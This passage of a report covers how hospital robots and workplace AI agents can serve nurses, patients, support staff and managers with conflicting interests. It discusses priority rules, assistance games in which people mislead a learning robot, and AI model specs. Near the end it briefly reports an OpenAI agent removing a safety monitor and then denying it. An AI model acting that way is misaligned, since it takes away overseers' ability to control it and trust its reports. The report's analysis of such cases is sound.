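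A right to decline also creates work for staff. Suppose the 30 patients on a ward each ask for something five times a day, and fetching it takes a nurse three minutes. If a fifth of the patients decline the robot, nurses have to make 30 trips a day, which take an hour and a half. If the hospital has already cut staff because of the robot, the nurses won't have that time. They would have a good reason to talk patients into accepting it.

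Managers might also misread the refusals. In the Berlin trial, one script had the pretend patient turn down a drink, and the robot's app recorded the delivery as not completed. The record was accurate, but a manager who judged a robot by completed deliveries would count the patient's choice as a failure by the robot.

### What an observer saw on American wards

Interviews depend on what people remember and think worth mentioning. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* instead draws on 53 hours of observation by a mechanical engineer, who watched nursing staff at a New England hospital over 16 sessions. It reports 78 barriers to using robots, grouped into 20 themes. The hospital had few robots, so most of the evidence comes from how staff treated other equipment.

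One emergency department spent $23,000 tying cables together so that nurses couldn't take them, but within about two weeks someone had cut many of the ties with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their own patient first, even at the expense of other nurses. Managers wanted the equipment to stay where it was, while a nurse wanted a cable for her patient, and taking it left the next nurse without one. Wards that share a robot could similarly hold on to it when other wards need it. Few nurses would predict in an interview that they would do this.

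Another conflict came from the design of one unit. Its designers had wanted to keep equipment out of families' sight, but a nurse there called the result "horrendous" for safe working. It is unclear whether families minded seeing equipment, since the study didn't include patients' perspectives. The nurses had to work around the decision every day, and a robot fetching supplies would have to as well.

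Some barriers were mundane. The emergency department's Wi-Fi didn't reach the corners, a problem that also severely hampered the Välkky robot in Helsinki. There were spills on floors and a bag of rubbish in a doorway. One nurse spent five to ten minutes looking for a small valve and didn't find it. A patient who had asked for a walker decided halfway to the toilet that they wanted a wheelchair. The nursing assistant could deal with that on the spot, but a robot sent to fetch the walker would have made a wasted trip.

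A list of 78 barriers doesn't show which matter most. The observer came only during the day and didn't follow staff who worked with children or psychiatric patients, the two groups that worried the health workers in the online survey. The units' managers also helped choose whom she watched.

### Fourteen weeks of designing robots together

In co-design, the people who would use a product or live with it help to design it, instead of just commenting when it is nearly finished. Bai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, describe a project led by Cornell Tech in which 22 people met for three hours a week to design robots for an emergency department, a sleep clinic and a long-term rehabilitation centre. Their ideas became robots in stages:

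1. In the first week, health workers from the three places answered the others' questions about their work.
2. In the second, the group used 3D-printed miniature rooms, like dolls' houses, to discuss space and daily routines.
3. The teams then drew storyboards, with 19 possible jobs for robots.
4. They turned some of these ideas into seven cardboard models.
5. Each team combined its ideas into one full-size robot, built on a mobile base that the researchers supplied.
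6. The teams presented the three robots at a public showcase.

Lessons on robotics, design and building ran alongside, so that people without technical training could judge what was feasible.

Cornell Tech's *Co-Designing Care* (2026) says nurses took part, but its list of participants doesn't identify any. The eight health workers included two emergency doctors, an art therapist, the head of sleep medicine and one person who didn't give a job. Two participants were residents of a rehabilitation centre, and most of the others were artists, programmers and makers. The emergency team had two doctors, a health worker trained in microbiology, five programmers and a maker. It designed a robot to guide patients and deliver medical kits. In most emergency departments, a nurse would have had a view on who should restock those kits, but no one on the team was listed as a nurse or a patient.

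Participation was unpaid and required up to 42 hours of meetings. That is a lot to ask of a nurse on rotating shifts or an unwell patient, and may explain some of the gaps.

The participants mostly decided what the robots did and how they looked, and they checked the researchers' summaries of their designs. But the researchers had already decided to focus on chores that burden health workers and had chosen the mobile base. A group that started from patients' complaints might not have wanted a robot at all. Hospital managers would decide whether to use the robots, and they hadn't committed to anything. The project ended with the showcase, without putting any of the robots into service.

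The designs contain at least one likely conflict. The rehabilitation robot was meant to entertain residents, remind them of their schedules and give staff information about their activities. A resident might enjoy the music but not want a record of how often they joined in. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which health workers put patients' safety first, while patients could experience monitoring as surveillance. A prototype can include both functions without resolving this conflict, but a working robot would need a rule about who sees the records and whether a resident can switch off the recording.

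Co-design changed some participants' minds. In the follow-up interviews, five of the nine said they now found healthcare robots more promising, three hadn't changed their view and one had become slightly less hopeful. That participant, a health worker and artist, had imagined robots doing everything and then learned about constraints such as cost. All nine were rating their earlier opinions from memory, and people who volunteer for an interview after 14 weeks probably enjoyed the project.

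Friese and colleagues also partly attribute the Berlin robot's high scores to co-design, since nursing staff had helped to shape its tasks and behaviour. They may be right, but they didn't test a robot designed without nurses, so we can't tell how much the nurses' involvement added.

### Where the groups agree and differ

The table compares what the groups said. The managers' answers come from an earlier survey of nurse managers that El-Gazar and colleagues cite.

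| | Nurses and other health workers | Patients | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use robots | High in Berlin, slightly below the midpoint in Port Said | Well below the midpoint in Port Said | Not asked |
| Usefulness | Hoped for help with lifting, fetching and routine checks | Doubtful in Port Said | Not asked |
| Emotional support | Wanted people to give it | Less negative about feelings than about usefulness | Doubted that robots could give it |
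| Jobs | Over half of those interviewed in Port Said were worried, but few raised it in the online survey | Not asked | Didn't expect robots to replace nurses |
| Declining a robot | Some wanted patients to have a choice | Hardly asked | Not asked |

The Port Said nurses and patients were both reluctant, but perhaps for different reasons. Nurses and managers disagreed most clearly about jobs. The managers may have been right that robots wouldn't replace nurses outright, but a hospital can instead hire fewer people, as UCSF did.

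Unfortunately, researchers asked managers little, even though managers controlled most of what the other groups wanted. Nurses wanted paid training time and patients wanted a person available when they refused a robot, but neither group can arrange this itself. Two of the American nurses wanted help with faults at any hour, which would need funding. Researchers could usefully ask managers which of these things the hospital would promise before it signed a contract.

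### How well opinions predict use

In Berlin, people who found the robot useful were much more likely to intend to use it, with a correlation of 0.74. They gave both answers in the same questionnaire, minutes after trying the robot, so the correlation is between two opinions. Researchers often treat intention to use a technology as the best available predictor of use, but none of these studies followed the same nurses from their first opinions to months of work with a robot.

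In the online survey, participants in Mexico and Chile rated delivery robots higher than the Americans did (6.2 against 5.8 out of 7) but were less likely to say they would use one in the next year or two (3.7 against 4.9). Londoño and colleagues suggest that cost and unequal access to technology explain this. If so, the answers about future use partly reflected whether people thought their hospital could afford a robot, and would be a poor guide to how they would treat one.

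The survey's example of a delivery robot was the TUG, which staff on a cancer ward kicked. The people who liked it on video were a different group, and they didn't have to unload it or have it interrupt their phone calls. Opinions formed before working with a robot can also be too negative. The Swedish nurses who expected RobCab to get in the way came to accept it.

Experience with robots might make opinions more reliable, but the Berlin study can't show whether it does. The nine participants with some experience had a higher median intention to use the robot than the rest (241 against 211), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only one of the nine had met robots at work. Seven had met them only in private life, where using something like a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't teach a nurse what it is like to share a ward with a delivery robot.

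Nurses' specific worries have matched later experience better than their general willingness to use robots. The Singapore nurses asked whether robots would add to their workload, and at MultiCare somebody had to walk beside the robots. The nurses also wanted faults fixed quickly. Quick repairs helped the robots in Odense and were missing in Sønderborg. This is partly hindsight, since people who list enough worries will get some of them right, and there is little sign in the hospitals described so far that robots are taking over nurses' clinical roles, which was another worry. The published findings from Singapore also don't mention lifts, which caused some of the bitterest complaints elsewhere.

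## Designing and evaluating workplace AI for several parties

Someone has to decide what a hospital robot does when it can't satisfy every group, even if the hospital has asked them all what they want and got honest answers. Designers can make that decision openly, by writing a rule, or without noticing, by leaving a group out of the formula the robot uses to choose its actions.

### Three rules for combining interests

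Let $c_i(a)$ be what party *i* loses if the robot takes action *a*, measured here in minutes. Three common rules for choosing the action are:

- Weighted sum: give each party a weight $w_i$ and choose the action with the lowest $\sum_i w_i c_i(a)$.
- Strict priority order: choose whatever is best for the top party, and consider the next party only to break a tie.
- Minimum guarantee: give each party a limit $m_i$, rule out any action with $c_i(a) > m_i$, and choose among the rest by some other rule.

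In this made-up example, a delivery robot arrives on a ward to collect a blood sample while the nurse who has to load the sample is preparing another patient's medicines. The robot can interrupt at once, ask at the next pause in the nurse's work, or wait until the nurse has finished. Loading takes the same time in each case, so the table leaves it out.

| Illustrative minutes lost | Patient waiting for the result | Nurse | Total |
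|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt at once | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Ask at the next pause | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait until the nurse has finished | 7 | 0 | 7 |

With equal weights, the robot waits, because waiting has the lowest total. If a strict priority order puts the waiting patient first, the robot interrupts at once. If the hospital guarantees that neither of them loses more than five minutes, the robot asks at the next pause, because that is the only action that meets the guarantee.

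No weights will make the robot choose the compromise of asking at the pause. If the nurse's weight is 1, asking at the pause beats interrupting only when the patient's weight is below 1, and beats waiting only when the patient's weight is above 1.33. The robot switches from waiting to interrupting as the patient's weight rises past about 1.14. It would also interrupt if its formula, like that of Siwek and Świetlicka's dispatcher, had no term for the nurse's lost time.

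A weighted sum requires someone to decide how many of a nurse's minutes are worth one of a patient's. A strict priority order avoids that question, but it would take eight minutes from the nurse to save the patient ten seconds. The UK pharmacies had a rule of this kind, and it kept the assistants' loading at the back of the queue. A minimum guarantee protects everyone up to a point, but sometimes no action satisfies it. If the nurse has no pause coming, both remaining actions break the five-minute limit, and the robot needs a fallback.

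The table also leaves out the patient whose medicines the nurse is preparing. If an interruption delays those medicines by eight minutes too, the total delay is 16 minutes. The robot would then interrupt only if the blood sample counted more than twice as much as everything else. Deciding whom to include can therefore matter as much as choosing the weights.

### Robots that learn from people who disagree

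Instead of setting the weights by hand, a designer could have the robot work out what people want by watching them. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a robot acts for a person but starts out unsure what that person wants. With only one person, both sides gain if the person teaches the robot well. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, asked what changes when the robot serves several people. In the main version of their model:

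1. Each person has preferences that the robot can't see.
2. Each person demonstrates what they want, for example by doing the task themselves.
3. The robot estimates everyone's preferences from the demonstrations.
4. It then acts to maximise some combination of their payoffs, such as the sum or the payoff of whoever is worst off.

The robot is trying to serve the group, but each person cares about their own payoff and may do better by misleading it. Suppose a robot learns how long to wait before calling for help by averaging what a nurse and a laboratory worker show it. The nurse wants it to wait ten minutes and the laboratory worker wants two, so if both are honest it waits six. But the nurse can get exactly ten by demonstrating a wait of 18, because the average of 18 and 2 is 10. In general, a person who wants the average of *N* demonstrations to come out at *t* should demonstrate

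$$s_i = Nt - \sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

where the sum covers everyone else's demonstrations. The laboratory worker can reason in the same way, and then the robot learns little about what either of them wants.

Fickinger and colleagues tested a more complex version with two simulated people moving around a small grid. One of them did best by being honest with the robot when the other had similar tastes, but by misleading it when the other's tastes were very different. This is a problem for hospitals, which most need honest information when the parties disagree.

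A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits how far designers can prevent people from misstating their preferences. If people care much more about the robot's later behaviour than about the demonstrations, any rule that never rewards misstatement must either restrict the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. A rule that uses chance can also choose randomly among rules of these two kinds. In the blood sample example, if the robot could only interrupt or wait, staff could choose by majority vote and nobody would gain by voting dishonestly. Adding the pause as a third option gives them a better choice but can also give them a reason to vote tactically.

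A strict priority order can be hard to manipulate. Under the UK pharmacies' rule, for example, an assistant gained nothing by calling a ward order urgent, even when the order really was urgent.

In a follow-up later that year, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly calculate the most effective false demonstration. Their real-world example of exaggeration is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters sent it extreme messages, and within 24 hours it was making racist comments.

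As a remedy, the follow-up also proposes that robots learn from work that has real consequences for the person doing it. Suppose a false demonstration loses someone at least one unit of reward, and influencing the robot can gain them at most *M* units. If they care more than *M* times as much about their own work as about the robot's behaviour, they never benefit from lying. Weaker consequences also help. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when the voters' own choices had direct consequences for them.

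On a real shift, a nurse who pretended to need 18 minutes would have to leave samples waiting that long, including those from the nurse's own patients, which would discourage some exaggeration. But a nurse who trains a robot for a week and then works beside it for two years still has a lot to gain by misleading it.

The theory is harder to apply to people who never teach the robot, such as the patients on the labour ward where a robot learned from expert coordinators. One version of the model assumes that each person's payoffs add up to the same total, so that nobody has more at stake than anyone else. This makes the payoffs easier to combine, but a patient waiting for an urgent result has more at stake than a porter waiting for a robot to move.

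### Whose instructions an AI model should follow

Companies that build general AI models have written down whose instructions their models should follow. A hospital robot that takes spoken orders could run on such a model, and the roles these companies define are useful even for robots that don't use one.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

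OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority and that the model should prioritize the higher level when instructions conflict. Developers and users can change the defaults but can't override the hard rules. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

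Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* does a similar job for Claude models. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. According to *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of the constitution in an unofficial web edition, the three deserve different kinds of trust, and Anthropic has the highest authority. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but doesn't fully fit some of its specialised ones, so a model Anthropic built for hospital robots might need different rules.

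In a hospital, the roles would look roughly like this:

| Role | Who fills it | Where it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | OpenAI or Anthropic | It has no contact with the ward |
| Developer or operator | The robot's vendor and the hospital | The vendor may want recordings that the hospital would rather not share |
| User | A nurse or pharmacist who gives the robot an order | Two nurses of equal rank may give conflicting orders |
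| Person affected | Usually a patient, a porter or the nurse who has to unload | They may have a lot at stake without giving the robot any instructions |

Nurses are the hardest to classify because their roles can change. A nurse who sends the robot for supplies is a user, but one who has to stop other work to unload it is doing support work on someone else's orders. Patients' roles can change too. A patient who asks the robot for water is probably a user, while a sedated patient whose blood it carries is not.

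Suppose the hospital tells the robot to collect samples without delay, and a nurse tells it to come back in ten minutes. The hospital ranks higher, so the robot should keep asking if the hospital meant its instruction as a fixed rule. If the hospital meant it as a default that nurses can change, the robot should come back later. The hospital can apply this distinction by fixing a few rules, such as never telling visitors about a patient's condition, and letting nurses change most of the others on the spot.

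OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. It doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. A similar argument can be made for obedient hospital robots. Staff can predict what an obedient robot will do and bargain over its rules, which would be difficult if the robot judged for itself who deserved to go first. But a nurse gains little from the robot's obedience if nobody consulted nurses about its instructions.

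People who give the model no instructions depend mainly on its other values. Under the October Spec, care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms. That should help a patient in the robot's way, but it doesn't settle how many minutes the patient can wait. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

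The new Spec also moves OpenAI's principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. In principle, a kitchen worker could now tell a robot to ignore whether it blocks the corridor, although the principle would mainly protect other people, such as a porter stuck behind the robot. The change may matter little in practice. Mowshowitz disliked it but reported an AI model's answer that users could already do this. A hospital could also forbid such orders in its own instructions.

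### What to settle before a robot starts work

The hospital cases suggest six requirements. Most need more from the hospital than from the robot's software.

Staff should be able to see the priority rule and find out why a robot has stopped. In Aabenraa, kitchen staff thought robots waiting their turn were broken, and a short message with an expected waiting time might have prevented that. People who lose out under a visible rule also know what to object to, but they learn how to get round it too. If everyone knows urgent samples go first, staff may start calling more samples urgent, so the hospital should check those labels now and then.

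The people who will do the support work need a say before the hospital chooses a machine. Nobody included the pharmacy assistants in the planning, for example, and they waited almost two years for their own chute. Porfirio and colleagues describe service blueprinting, a method that designers have seldom applied to robots. It charts what the customer sees alongside the work that staff do, both in front of the customer and out of sight. A hospital could draw such a chart for one delivery, write a job title beside every step and ask the people with those jobs whether they have the time. In Sønderborg this might have revealed some of the 21 steps missing from the deputy kitchen manager's account.

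Porfirio and colleagues also warn against turning support work into a game. Playfulness makes people more willing to help a robot, but an employer can use it to get extra work out of them. Naming the Danish robots Prop and Berta was harmless, but it didn't save the porters any time.

Robots should ask for help when someone is free to give it, since checking for idle staff almost halved the calls in the Freiburg simulation. Siwek and Świetlicka cite earlier work on an office robot that estimated who was available before deciding whom to ask. On a ward, such estimates could require tracking staff movements, which many nurses would resent. A "not now" button would be simpler. If nobody can help within a set time, a porter should carry the item.

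Patients also need a practical way to decline. In Helsinki, that would have included knowing that a nurse was operating the robot Välkky. The hospital should treat a refusal as a limit on what the robot may do. If it only weighed refusals against minutes saved, enough minutes could outweigh any objection. The hospital also needs a default for patients who can't answer, though their relatives may disagree with it.

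A named person whom staff can phone should be able to change the rules, as the technical manager in Odense did when letters kept ending up on the floor. That person needs time for the job, access to the software and the authority to move a robot. They should also seek out complaints from people who don't use the robot, such as the mail worker in Odense.

Finally, managers should agree in advance on what would make them withdraw the robot, because MultiCare took about two years to give up on machines that many nurses avoided. They might withdraw it if the ward's nurses are losing time overall after six months, or if staff use it for less than a third of the jobs it could do. These conditions are easier to agree on before managers have defended the purchase to a board. The contract also has to let them leave without paying for years of idle robots.

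### Reporting results for each party

An evaluation should report separate results for each party, because a total can hide a loss. Siwek and Świetlicka similarly recommend assessing a dispatch rule on both the service it provides and the demands it makes on staff. A hospital could start with these measures:

| Party | What to measure | What a total can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Delays by urgency, refusals, harm | Faster linen but slower urgent samples |
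| Nurses and doctors | Support work, interruptions, time with patients | Work that has moved from porters to nurses |
| Support staff | Time lost in corridors and lifts, changes to shifts and breaks | Dishes that pile up for the evening shift |
| Managers | Full cost, including building work and staff time | Savings that come from hiring fewer people |
| Vendor | Payments received, data collected, hours its own staff spend helping | Robots that work only while engineers are there |

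The count of support work should include time staff spend waiting for the robot, and the vendor shouldn't do the counting. In a short study, an observer with a stopwatch would probably work better than asking busy nurses to log every minute.

The hospital should also record how often people could have used the robot but didn't. Suppose 1,000 jobs a month suit the robot and staff give it 200, all of which it completes. The vendor can report a 100% completion rate, although staff did 80% of the suitable jobs themselves.

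Fickinger and colleagues' work gives a reason to take non-use seriously. A nurse who walks to the laboratory instead of using the robot spends more time and effort than someone who ticks a box for or against it. Non-use is still imperfect evidence of what nurses want, because some may avoid a robot to make a point in a pay dispute and others may never have learned to call it.

Workarounds are harder to record, because staff won't report them if they expect to get into trouble. The robot could log how often people press the emergency stop, but not who they are. An anonymous survey helped the pharmacy managers learn what the assistants had been putting up with. Managers would probably stop getting useful information if they used either source to discipline staff.

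The hospital should begin with a pilot before it buys any robots. A hospital planning robots for eight wards could introduce them on two wards every three months, in random order, and compare the wards that have robots with those still waiting. This would separate the robots' effects from those of a bad winter or a new staffing policy. The comparison would be less reliable for studying shared lifts, because a robot on one ward can delay people from another. The vendor's support staff should be absent for the last part of the pilot, as they will be after the sale.

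The evaluation should continue after the novelty has worn off. First impressions can be too favourable, as the executives' were at MultiCare, or too harsh, as the nurses' were with RobCab in Sweden. Repeating the same measurements after one and two years would reveal either mistake, provided the hospital keeps collecting the data after interest in the robot fades.

### Who should have the last word

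A manager might reasonably object that this gives too many people a say. Managers are legally accountable for what happens in the hospital, and they see costs that staff on a single ward don't. If every party had a veto, some robots that would help patients would never be adopted. When no action meets everyone's minimum guarantee, someone has to choose which guarantee to break.

It is right for an accountable manager to make that choice. But because managers are accountable, they should also want good information, which the managers of the two UK pharmacies lacked. The requirements mostly oblige managers to ask people before setting a rule and to explain it afterwards. The exception is the patient's right to decline, which a manager shouldn't be able to trade away for faster deliveries.

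Participation also takes time away from patients. If all 22 people in Cornell Tech's project had attended every session, they would have spent 924 hours on it, and no hospital can do that for every purchase. Most decisions need much less. Talking with five pharmacy assistants for two hours each would have taken ten hours. If those conversations had saved the assistants half an hour of extra work a day in total, they would have made up that time in 20 working days.

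People may exaggerate when a hospital consults them, as the theory predicts. A nurse who dislikes the robot can overstate the interruptions it causes, and a manager who wants it can overstate the savings. Hospitals can compare what people say with what they do during the pilot. They should also expect honest disagreement, since a five-minute wait can be trivial to one person and serious to another.

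Better design can't settle disputes over pay and staffing, even if a hospital presents them as design problems. The nurses at Good Samaritan who wanted staff to cover their breaks would still have wanted that if Moxi had never got lost. An evaluation can measure how many hours a robot frees, and the union and managers can then argue about who should get those hours.

### How far software agents are similar

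AI agents that schedule shifts, answer messages or write code at work can raise many of the same conflicts as hospital robots. One group may buy the agent, another may instruct it and a third may have to correct its mistakes. Correcting them is support work that managers can overlook just as easily. An agent that fills a rota also needs a way to choose between two people who both want Sunday off.

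Hospital robots are most comparable to AI agents with a narrow job and a fixed queue, because those agents' priority rules can be as definite as a pharmacy robot's. The comparison is weaker for agents that interpret open-ended instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. Such a misunderstanding is less likely with a delivery robot that has a fixed set of jobs.

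Some agents have also acted against the people overseeing them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that an OpenAI agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The robots in Sønderborg blocked corridors but didn't mislead anyone about it. An evaluation of software agents therefore has to check the agents' reports of their work against independent logs.

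People can see a robot in a corridor, and some can switch it off. But if an AI agent changes someone's shift overnight, that person may not know that an agent did it or whom to ask for a correction. An agent can also carry information from one person to another. If it helps a nurse in the morning and a manager in the afternoon, the nurse may not want it to repeat their conversation to the manager.

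OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Model Spec, and found that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has since released newer models. According to Constantin, OpenAI admitted in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec. Even full compliance would show only that a model follows OpenAI's rules, not that an employer using the model had divided the benefits and burdens fairly.

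To test for that, developers could give an agent conflicting requests from two employees of equal rank, along with private information about a third, and score the result separately for each of the three. They could then have one employee exaggerate, to see whether that employee gets a better result, and swap the employees' job titles while keeping the requests the same. If the agent favors a request when it comes from a manager but not when it comes from a nurse, the developers should find out whether anyone intended that.
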